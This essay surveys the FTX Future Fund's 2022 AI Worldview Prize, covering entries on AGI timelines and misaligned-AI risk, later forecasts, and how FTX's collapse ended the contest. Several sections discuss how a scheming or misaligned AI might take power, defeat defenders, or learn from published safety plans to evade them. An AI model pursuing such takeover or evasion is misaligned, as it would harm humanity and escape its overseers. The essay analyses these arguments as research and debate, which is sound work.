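1. The programming language Python is a classical symbolic system. Nobody has to infer this, because people wrote its grammar and published it.
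2. Language models write Python with almost no grammatical errors, although nobody gives them the grammar. They learn the statistical patterns in a large number of examples.
3. So a network can imitate the output of a symbolic system without working like one.
4. A network's fluency in English therefore does not show that the human mind manages English without symbols and rules.

An example from Python's history shows what the imitation might lack. In 2018, Python's developers proposed a new operator that lets a programmer store a value and test it in the same line. A model trained mostly on older code would have no basis for treating such lines as legal, and it might also learn the wrong form from students' mistakes. A human programmer can look up the rule once and use it correctly from then on. cveres concluded that deep learning does well where a symbolic system has produced plenty of examples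 to copy, but struggles where people use symbols to plan or create.

The four steps make a good argument about the human mind, but they give little support to a probability near zero. Even if people think with symbols and rules, a machine might do the same jobs in another way, and the prize's definition depended on what AI does to the world, not on how it works. A probability near zero also requires ruling out the combination Marcus recommends, deep learning with symbolic reasoning. In the essay's summary, this combination "apparently" will not lead to AGI either, but in the conclusion, it could produce very powerful systems.

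cveres ends by recalling J. C. R. Licklider, who proposed in 1960 that people and computers should work as partners until machines could think for themselves. Licklider joked that this period might last 10 years or 500, and cveres thinks nobody today can predict the date any better. But someone that uncertain has no basis for 97% confidence that AGI is more than 20 years away. That uncertainty might justify lowering Beckstead's 20%, though probably not to 3%.

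### An accident that stops the industry

In *AGI timelines: ignore the social factor at their peril* (2022), Trevor Klee accepted for the sake of argument that the technology might work, but predicted that the public would not allow it. He argued for reducing the 2043 figure to 2% and said he was aiming at the $1.5 million prize, though he thought the prizes were much too large and did not expect to win one. He could use the money for his pharmaceutical work or, if he won one of the smaller awards, for his rent. The entry was one of the three that Ramakrishnan posted, and it received 10 points and no comments.

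Klee's model was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Nobody died, and there was no clear rise in cancer nearby. But the accident happened within two weeks of the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about the cover-up of a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, and 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September. According to Klee, reactor construction around the world peaked that year, and the United States authorised no new reactors until 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled in the meantime.

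He expected AI to follow the same course. Before AGI, companies would sell specialised systems that could plan and make management decisions, and one of them would cause a frightening, well-publicised accident. In one scenario, a school's AI security system keeps the building locked down during a shooting, trapping students inside. In another, a drug cartel uses an automated laboratory to design new kinds of methamphetamine, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration takes control of AI development. A military accident might have the same effect. Officials would then impose so many rules that progress would slow for decades. He thought China would also restrict AI, because its government had repeatedly accepted lower growth to protect its control over society.

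Klee complained that Beckstead's reasons for his dates were all technical. This was true of the reasons in the announcement, but Beckstead had already allowed for government delays in his figures. Klee therefore had to show that such delays were much more likely than Beckstead thought.

The size of the reduction is the hardest part to defend. Suppose, generously, that Beckstead's 20% included no chance of a clampdown, and that an effective clampdown would rule out AGI before 2043. To bring 20% down to 2%, the clampdown would have to be 90% likely. The accident would have to happen before anyone built AGI, governments would have to react strongly, and every country capable of building AGI would have to hold back until 2043. Klee wrote that none of his four civilian scenarios would end AI development. A 50% chance of an effective clampdown is easier to believe and would bring the figure to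 10%, exactly the threshold for $500,000, so a more modest claim might have given him a better chance of winning money.

He also questioned the whole exercise. He had studied geosciences, where researchers published scores of papers on how to estimate the probability of a given amount of warming before they agreed on any estimate. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) explains its models and assumptions before it states its probabilities, and he thought the fund should do the same. In an exchange on Klee's blog, someone from the fund doubted that 20 postdoctoral researchers could bring AGI forecasting to a comparable standard in six months, and said the fund would certainly have organised such a project if it had thought they could. That doubt is a fair reason not to expect an IPCC report on AGI, but it does not explain why the fund could not set out its own assumptions in more detail.

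### The forecasts since 2022

The 2043 question is still open, but some of these entrants' predictions have already been partly tested. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves a rise of about fiftyfold. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

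This progress is evidence against cveres's claim that deep learning struggles with planning, since a model can hardly finish hours of work without some ability to plan. It is weaker evidence against the claim about symbols, because today's coding systems write programs, run them and read the results, which means a classical symbolic system does part of the work. They can also look up an unfamiliar rule in Python's documentation, as a human programmer would. A supporter of Marcus could say this is the combination of deep learning and symbolic systems he had asked for. That would support part of cveres's argument but weaken its conclusion, because the combination works much better than the essay's summary suggested.

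porby's argument has held up better so far. Developers have made models far more capable by letting them work through many written steps, which is how one would get around the limit on a single run. But a long time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is a long way from AI that changes the world as much as the automation of every job.

Hobbhahn's record is mixed. He thought a model like GPT-5 could be transformative, though he did not consider this the most likely outcome, and GPT-5 was not transformative in the prize's sense. In December 2023, he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier, and in a later review of his post he gave a substantial probability to AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026. It is very unlikely that such a system existed by then, because the best model in METR's January 2026 measurements could complete a task of about five hours only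 half the time. He also withdrew his one argument for later dates. He had measured hardware by a number format that AI developers had largely stopped using, and once he accounted for the newer formats, he found that hardware was improving faster than he had assumed.

Opinion about Cotra's model has moved in his direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that most of the model's disputed assumptions held up against criticism, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. According to the post, current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later dates come mostly from people who expect today's approach to fail.

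Forecasts from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are much further apart than the differences between their questions can easily explain. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Metaculus median for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

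Multiplying the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is rough because each answer is a group median. Beckstead's reconstructed curve gives about 26% for the same date, so the experts of 2026 were more confident of AGI by mid-century than he had been in 2022. Adopting their view would still have left his figure for 2043 below the 45% threshold, but adopting the Metaculus median would have raised it above 50%, and the argument that persuaded him would have won $500,000. Klee and cveres would have won nothing in either case.

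The definitions account for some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The prize's version included physical jobs but did not require that standard. Small changes in wording have large effects. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* describes a survey in which AI experts gave a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks better than people by 2032, but expected the automation of all jobs to take much longer. The commenter suspected that the experts had not thought carefully about the second question, or that they expected people to keep preferring humans for some work. The prize's definition already allowed for such a preference.

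The Forecasting Research Institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But fast progress on benchmarks does not show when AGI will arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher lists fourteen common mistakes in such forecasts, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, a steady series of small improvements. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, METR's time horizons could keep growing for years without showing how far away AGI is.

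## Entries about the risk from misaligned AI

An entry that lowered Beckstead's 15% risk figure below 3% would have earned $1.5 million. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), posted on 18 October by the health economist Alex Bates under the name Froolow, arrived at 1.6% without any new argument about AI itself. It argued that people who multiply a chain of uncertain probabilities, as Carlsmith did, overlook how the uncertainty affects the answer. The essay received 111 points and 63 comments, more of each than any other possible entry on the EA Forum's list. Toby Pilditch's even longer *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* appeared two weeks later and came third for points, but drew none of the public criticism that Bates's essay did.

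### The survey and the simulation

Carlsmith's own probabilities did not fit the prize question. Besides the differences in timing, Bates thought they did not separate AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. So Bates surveyed readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as experts, fully or marginally. They gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened:

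| Step | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses control | 57.0% | 75.9% |
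| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| The same risk, asked about directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step replaces Carlsmith's first and takes out deliberate misuse, which the prize question excluded.

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. Each is calculated by converting the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. With this average, 99.99% counts as a much stronger claim than 99%, whereas the two are almost the same in an ordinary average.

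The fifth step, whether people could still stop a misbehaving AGI, explains only a little over half of the gap between the experts and everyone else, though Bates thought it explained almost all of it. Giving everyone the experts' 75.9% on that step alone would raise the 18.7% to about 25%, well short of 29.6%.

For the simulation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to ask why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer to the first step at random, then a random person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risk estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds for all 5,000 was 1.6%, and the ordinary mean was 9.65%.

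### Why most of the products are small

Suppose a catastrophe needs only two independent steps. Each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and both values are equally likely.

| The two steps | Product | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 81% | 25% |
| One 90%, the other 10% | 9% | 50% |
| Both 10% | 1% | 25% |

The median product is 9%, but the mean is 25%. A high value cannot make up for a low one, because 90% of 10% is only 9%. The ratio of mean to median grows with every step, and with six such steps the mean is more than 20 times the median. Bates was therefore right that most combinations are low and a few are very high.

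But the uncertainty has not lowered the mean. Each step averages 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. For any independent X and Y, the mean of XY equals the mean of X times the mean of Y, however widely the values spread. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed out that the mean could be found without running 5,000 trials. Bates took the ordinary average of the answers to each step, multiplied the six averages and got 9.74%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the simulation's result.

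The estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because a geometric mean of odds tends to exaggerate in whichever direction most of the numbers lie. Most answers on single steps were above 50%, so this average pushed them up and gave a starting figure of 18.7%, when ordinary averages would have given 9.7%. Most of the products were far below 50%, so the same kind of average pushed the result down from 9.7% to 1.6%. Bates conceded that switching from averaging to multiplying within one table was "a tiny bit naughty", but had wanted to start from the calculation other people were already making.

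### Which average is a fair price for a bet?

A commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no connection to the judging, argued that the prize's betting definition of probability determines which average to use. In one of his examples, you win a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time. You think both are equally likely, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean of those two chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

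Now suppose a bet pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. With a 25% chance of winning, you gain $5 on average. At 9%, you seem to lose $11, so you would turn it down. But over many games, with a newly chosen second coin each time, you would win a quarter of them and regret having refused.

Another commenter found the same problem in the essay's own results, which gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, more than the supposed total of 1.6%.

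Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling forecasts, that the contest had allowed other conceptions of probability, and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher whom several commenters cited, also recommended the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasters' opinions, and it had beaten the ordinary mean and the median in two large tests. But he recommended the ordinary mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The 5,000 results seem to fit that second case, since Bates described them as worlds we might be living in, and we live in only one.

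### Mixing one person's answers with another's

This all assumes that the steps are independent. If the probabilities in the two-step example are always both high or both low, their product is 81% or 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledged in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

When Bates multiplied each real respondent's six answers, the mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the invented respondents. Skipped questions may account for a little of the difference, but most of it must come from correlation. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high ones for others, and the simulation broke up those combinations.

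Drawing answers at random also spread the lowest answers across more forecasts, and one low answer is enough to make the whole product small. By Bates's count, ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. If everyone answered every question, at least 37% of the randomly drawn forecasts would include one or more of those 19 answers, compared with 24% of the real respondents' forecasts.

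Whether to keep the correlation depends on its source. If some people are pessimistic about everything, mixing their answers with other people's removes a bias. But an AGI that can fool its developers during testing may also be harder to stop later, in which case the estimate should include the link between the steps. Bates called correlation the strongest argument against the method. Bates thought the effect might be lowering the result by about half, which was too much to ignore but not enough to invalidate the approach.

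The same 42 people therefore support very different totals:

| Calculation | Risk | Threshold prize |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | None |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% | None |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the mean | 17.3% | None |
| Mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% | None |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | $1.5 million |
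| Mix people's answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | $1.5 million |

As a betting price, the survey supports something between about 10% and 17%, which would have left Beckstead roughly where he started. (This is weak confirmation of his 15%, since the respondents came from the communities that already worried about AI.)

The 1.6% figure was also sensitive to a few people's answers. When Bates followed a commenter's suggestion to drop the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%, the threshold for a $500,000 prize. Another reader asked whether Bates had dropped the high answers as well as the low ones, which matters because dropping only the low ones would raise any average.

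### One chain or many routes

Several commenters objected to estimating the risk as a chain of steps that must all happen, because doubt about any step lowers the total. One commenter ran thousands of trials that drew each of six probabilities at random from between 10% and 90%. Each probability averages 50%, so the product of all six averages 1.6%. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered at random would therefore, on average, give an estimate below the threshold for the $1.5 million prize.

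If the list instead contains six things that must all go right for people to keep control, answering at random again gives a 98.4% chance of disaster. Nate Soares, whose essay Yonatan Cale had raised with Beckstead, thinks this second description is closer to the truth.

Bates answered that a good model multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen and adds those of separate routes to the same outcome, and that people who believe in many routes should publish a model with numbers. A search of the forums had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put other probabilities into it. That is a fair complaint about the literature, but the lack of a published alternative does not make the chain correct. Bates had tested the structure by merging the six steps into four, which hardly changed the 1.6%. This is a good check for redundant steps, but it cannot detect a missing route.

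### What is a low-risk world?

Bates cared less about the 1.6% figure than about the claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the comments, Bates explained this with an analogy about a house buyer. The buyer hears that homes in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns from a builder that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for all others. The buyer should now find out who did the wiring, because a house with a 1% risk needs hardly any precautions, while one with a 50% risk should be rewired or sold. Bates similarly wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which kind of world we are in, starting with whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to take over.

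The risk to the house depends on a fact, who did the wiring, but the spread of survey answers might not reflect any such fact. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One is sure that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy (a 1% risk) or very hard (a 99% risk), and does not know which. Only the second believes in safe worlds and dangerous worlds, but respondents gave a single number, so the two look identical. The spread of answers mainly measures how much people disagree with one another.

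Ross added that splitting the possibilities into worlds helps a funder only if the split is based on something the funder cannot change. Suppose a quarter of respondents think aligned AGI will be easy to build and the rest think it nearly impossible. If the difference lies in the nature of the problem, safety work may be close to useless in both cases. But if it depends on whether careful or careless developers build AGI, a funder can try to affect which of them does. Ross welcomed the attention to uncertainty but said that the Future Fund already did more of this kind of reasoning than Bates might expect. He did not think the essay would win a prize for changing the estimates. It would have been a reasonable candidate for one of the $50,000 awards.

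### Will AI systems pursue goals, and bad ones?

Unlike Bates, Katja Grace (2022) directly challenged premises like Carlsmith's in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She took the classic argument for existential risk from AI to rest on three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and they will be able to overpower humanity. AI Impacts (2022), the research group that published her essay, described it as presenting sixteen weaknesses in the argument.

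People give three main reasons for the first claim. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will pay for them. Training may produce them even if nobody intends it. And a system whose choices conflict wastes effort, so it may become more consistent over time. Grace replied that "goal-directed" has several meanings. Customers want software that gets things done, and software can do that while pursuing goals loosely and inconsistently, as people do. The argument for catastrophe needs a system that pursues a goal as far as possible in any circumstances, and commercial demand may never produce one.

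Against the second claim, she argued that AI might learn human values from examples just as well as image generators learn to make convincing human faces, although nobody wrote down what a face looks like. The weak point of this argument is that a system can represent human values accurately without being motivated by them.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace's objections one by one. They argued that existing work already addresses the objections, or that slightly rewording the argument for AI risk avoids them. They also thought current alignment techniques were probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe. But they did not go into how hard alignment is, or how likely a solution is without special effort. Beckstead's figure depends on both, so a reader who agreed with them on every point still could not tell whether the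 risk was 10% or 60%.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* stressed competition, arguing that whoever has AGI will have an enormous incentive to have it improve itself, and saw no reason why that should be difficult. This argument supports the claim about overpowering humanity much more than the claim about goals. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* found all three claims likely, but agreed that rejecting any one of them would change the overall assessment.

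Grace cannot have written the essay for the prize, because she dated it 31 August, more than three weeks before the announcement. AI Impacts put it on its blog in October, and it later appeared under the prize's tag. AI Impacts cites the essay in a later list of arguments about AI risk, but to support a different worry, that people who agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. Under Beckstead's rulings, such a catastrophe would not have counted towards the 15%.

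### Could an AI overpower everyone else?

Two essays on the Alignment Forum's list for the prize take opposite sides on whether a misaligned AI could permanently take power from humanity, the step on which Bates's experts and the other respondents differed most.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, distinguish AI that works towards short-term goals from AI with long-term plans of its own. They expect AI to easily outperform people at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as writing code or proving a theorem. They expect it to have less of an edge in running a country or a company for decades, because the world is too chaotic for extra calculation to help much beyond a certain point. They argue that a scheming AI would therefore have little advantage over people with powerful short-term AI tools. They acknowledge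 stating their claims more confidently than they hold them, and believe only that the claims are more likely true than false.

The best reply is that taking power may not require decades of foresight. An AI that can copy itself, work very fast and break into computer systems might take power through a series of short tasks, each with quick feedback. The argument also depends on the short-term tools being reliable. If they share the scheming AI's flaws, the people using them lose their advantage.

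Barak has since joined OpenAI to work on safety. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, published in January 2025, he wrote that AI safety will not solve itself, but that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He had therefore kept the main conclusion of his earlier essay with Edelman. That essay was almost certainly not a prize entry, since they published it in late November 2022, after FTX had gone bankrupt.

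Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* whether an AGI that careful developers keep under control could protect everyone from one that somebody careless builds later. He was pessimistic because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them, and an attacker who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once. Unlike the attacker's AGI, the defenders' AGI also has to respect laws and property and wait for cautious people to approve its plans.

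A defender's best answer is a long head start, which could let careful developers use their systems to strengthen computer security and prepare vaccines before a dangerous rival exists. They would also have far more computing power. Byrnes has since become more doubtful that anyone will get such a head start. In his *Foom & Doom* posts of 2025, he expected a new, more brain-like kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research. The tag does not show whether he meant the 2022 essay as an entry.

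How far could either essay have moved the 15%? Borrowing Carlsmith's 40% for this step gives a rough idea. If the other steps stay fixed, the risk changes in proportion:

| If this step moves from 40% to | The risk becomes | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | The edge of $1.5 million |
| 19% | 7% | $500,000 |
| 93% | 35% | $500,000 |
| 100% | 37.5% | $500,000 |

Barak and Edelman would have had to convince Beckstead that a takeover was about half as likely as he thought. Byrnes would have had to make him almost certain that the defence would fail, and even complete certainty would have left the risk at only half of the 75% needed for the largest prize. Anyone who defends a single premise in a chain faces this limit, since no premise can be more than 100% likely.

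### An experiment on competition for power

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used small simulated worlds to test part of the argument that misaligned AI is a risk. They tested *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to want certain things, such as resources or freedom of action. They used a definition of power from earlier work by Alex Turner, in which a position gives an agent power if it is a good starting point on average across many possible goals.

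The experiment used two agents in a grid maze, one standing for a human and the other for an AI. The human agent learned first. Its behaviour was then held fixed while the AI learned to respond, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. The experiment was repeated with many randomly chosen pairs of goals to compare how much power each position gave each agent.

Positions that gave the AI more power tended to give the human less, even when the two agents' goals were unrelated. Competition faded only when Harris and Suo made the goals similar enough. When they let the agents plan further ahead, power also became concentrated in fewer positions, such as the middle of a maze.

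The experiment supports the claim that conflict does not require hostile goals. It is much weaker evidence about real AI systems, because the agents were ideal planners in tiny worlds and the researchers drew their goals at random, whereas developers train systems towards goals that people want, even if imperfectly. The results also don't show how similar the goals of a real system and its users will be, which is what matters for the 15%. The work does not appear on the Alignment Forum's current list for the prize.

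### Entries without a number

Of the works described here, only Bates's was designed to produce a figure directly comparable with the 15%. The rules did not require one, since the fund would measure how far Beckstead's view changed, not what the entrant believed. But Beckstead would have had to work out for himself how an essay on a single premise affected the overall probability, and he might reasonably have decided that the effect was small.

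Such essays had a more realistic chance at the smaller awards. The maze experiments could have informed the fund's view without moving any of its probabilities to a threshold. Peter S. Park's *Why do we post our AI safety plans on the Internet?* could have done the same. It warned that future AI systems might learn from those plans how to evade them. Grace's list looks most like what the fund wanted for its $200,000 critique prize, but the date she gave it was too early for it to count as new work.

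## How the collapse of FTX ended the prize

The contest ran normally almost until FTX failed. Beckstead was still answering readers' questions on 1 November 2022, and his team was posting entries on 5 November. When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the deadline was six weeks away.

### From the run to the bankruptcy

FTX's trouble began on 2 November, when CoinDesk (2022) reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held too much of its wealth in a token, FTT. FTX had created FTT, so the token would be worth little if people lost confidence in FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. Binance, a larger exchange, considered rescuing FTX but decided against it on 9 November, and FTX ran short of cash, as Forkast reported.

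FTX could not pay because it no longer had its customers' deposits. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda, as Howcroft reported. He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. At a later hearing, a witness testified that FTX "never had the crypto" it would have needed to return customers' coins, according to Blockworks' *Judge approves FTX bankruptcy plan*.

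Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the team's resignation to Thursday, 10 November. Howcroft gives the 11th, probably because the EA Forum recorded the resignation letter at 2:04 that morning, when it was still Thursday evening in America. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to break its promises on many grants, but did not mention the prize.

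Some readers thought the staff had resigned too soon. Alex Catalán Flores asked why they had not at least worked out their notice, since they could have helped grantees more with access to the fund's documents and emails. A commenter called RAB recommended waiting up to 72 hours for more facts, because the resignations would look foolish if FTX had merely taken risks and lost. Another commenter, Jason, considered the risk of looking foolish acceptable, arguing that any usable money left would be in the foundation and would not disappear because the staff had gone.

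The contest needed its staff as much as its money. The threshold prizes depended on changes in Beckstead's beliefs, and he no longer had a fund to direct. Nobody who stayed at FTX could have judged the entries as the rules described.

About nine hours after the letter appeared, a reader named Remmelt asked in the comments whether anyone would still evaluate the entries. Greg Colbourn replied half an hour later that he hoped others would step in to complete the contest. In another comment, he wrote that he imagined it was "no longer happening". FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day.

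### A personal note instead of a cancellation

Beckstead added a note at the top of the original announcement, which he had written with colleagues. Writing "purely in a personal capacity", he said that he no longer worked at the fund and that it now seemed "very unlikely" that anyone would receive a prize. He said he was very sad about the disruption to participants and encouraged them to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy planned to run in 2023.

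The note is undated, but he must have written that last part after Open Philanthropy decided on its contest. An entrant was still asking on 13 November whether another funder would replace the money, and the entrant had an answer by 22 November. The current version of the note therefore probably dates from between those two days, or soon after.

Beckstead was making a prediction. He had already resigned, so he had no authority to cancel the prize. Open Philanthropy also wrote only that the competition was likely "no longer moving forward". The Future Fund does not seem to have ever formally cancelled the prize.

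The rules did not clearly allow the fund to cancel the contest. Its right to change them had ended on 7 October, and its right to discontinue the prizes began only after 23 December. FTX collapsed between those dates. The lack of a clear right to cancel made no practical difference, because the contest had lost its judges and its source of money within a day.

### What the entrants could claim

By entering, people had accepted that the fund had final discretion over every prize, that they could not appeal, and that FTX Philanthropy and its affiliates would not be liable for any damages related to the contest. The fund had also not named a winner, so it did not owe anyone a specific sum.

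The entrants' best argument was that the fund had promised to award at least six prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total. A court might have had to decide whether the fund's final discretion, or the clause on damages, could override such a definite promise. But no entrant could show that they would have won one of the six prizes. Divided equally among the 40 or so texts under the prize's tag, $195,000 comes to less than $5,000 each, too little to pay for much of a lawsuit.

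Colbourn asked why the fund and the foundation did not seem to have any money of their own that was safe from FTX's failure. A commenter called Dancer found part of the answer in the New York Times, which had quoted an interview Bankman-Fried gave it the month before. He had said his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he did not have enough ready cash for an endowment to make sense. Another commenter, Aleks_K, thought this had been fairly well known among effective altruists, since the fund's grants had come from all kinds of sources. Aleks_K guessed that people had not been alarmed because they trusted the foundation's staff.

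Colbourn suggested that Bankman-Fried could have given hard-to-sell assets to the foundation and let it choose when to sell them. He conceded that this might not have helped much, because the assets would have been FTT and shares in FTX.

Howcroft explains that under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments that a company made within 90 days before its bankruptcy. The contest opened 49 days before FTX filed, so even if FTX had paid the prize money in cash into a separate account on the first day, its creditors could have tried to get it back.

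### Grantees who were waiting and grantees who had been paid

People with grants had firmer promises than the entrants did, and often more to lose. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student, was waiting for $158,000, about four-fifths of the minimum total that the fund had promised the contest's entrants. He had started his PhD in October and expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. Howcroft reports that his college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

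Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects overall, based on announcements on the fund's website. The announcements don't show how much of this money the fund had paid.

Grantees who already had their money worried about having to give it back. Peter Slattery, who had recently received a grant, wrote within hours of the resignation letter that he would not spend it for now. Another commenter warned him about *clawbacks*, legal demands for the return of money that a company paid out before it went bankrupt. Entrants did not have this problem because the fund had not awarded any prizes.

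On 5 February 2023, FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who did not. It did not mention the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen of the fund's grantees, told Howcroft that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Their grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and many of the grantees planned to "sit tight". One American student who had received more than $150,000 was already trying to return it.

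### How the estate treated the foundation's money

A bankruptcy estate collects what a failed company owns or can recover and distributes it to its creditors. FTX's estate treated the foundation mainly as a source of money to recover, and in July 2023 it sued the foundation and several life-science entities for more than $71 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023). FTX had declined to tell Howcroft whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. The lawsuit suggests that it was not, since the estate treated it as an outsider holding the bankrupt companies' money.

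Some of the larger recipients gave everything back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several well-known effective altruist organisations, paid the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. *Organizations that return FTX funds*, written anonymously by someone whose organisation had heard from the estate's lawyers, urged others to take legal advice before returning money, and to consider a second opinion if the advice was to pay.

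In the court papers for the Effective Ventures settlement, the FTX estate's lawyers said it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of Effective Ventures' onward grants. The deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. This protected only grantees whom the estate had not already sued and who had not agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the local limit was six years, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would go to the trouble over a relatively small grant. Another grantee had waited for the deadline to pass and then donated the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly.

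In 2024, FTX proposed to pay most of its creditors up to 118% of their claims, valued in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy, Forkast reported. The court approved the plan in *Order confirming Chapter 11 plan* (2024), filed on 8 October. The estate was still paying creditors in 2026, with one payment due on 31 March, according to CoinDesk's *FTX estate sets next creditor payout date* (2026). In June 2026, a trust that recovers money for the creditors dropped a $1.15 billion lawsuit against a Bitcoin mining company, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026) reported.

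No entrant seems to have received any money from the fund or the estate. The estate pays people with accepted claims against the bankrupt companies. An entrant who had not won anything had lost at most a chance at a prize, and the foundation offering it was probably not one of those companies. It is unclear whether any entrant filed a claim.

### Two weeks in, with five to go

In November 2022, people with unfinished entries had to decide quickly whether to finish them. On 13 November, Arel (2022) wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* that he had just spent a couple of weeks working through the arguments about AI risk from first principles. He had planned to spend another five weeks on research and writing, which would have taken him to 18 December, five days before the deadline. To help him plan, he asked how likely it was that a funder such as Open Philanthropy would step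 in. Within half an hour, a reader created a market on the question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts.

Arel could at least still save the five weeks. People who had finished their essays had already spent that time, and they had lost the chance to influence a large philanthropic budget as well as the chance at the money. An essay that changed Beckstead's mind could have redirected that budget in October, but by mid-November it could change only his personal opinion.

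Some people published anyway. Marius Hobbhahn did so within days of the bankruptcy, and at least one other author did so as late as 18 December. Open Philanthropy had announced its own contest by then, so late authors may have had that contest in mind.

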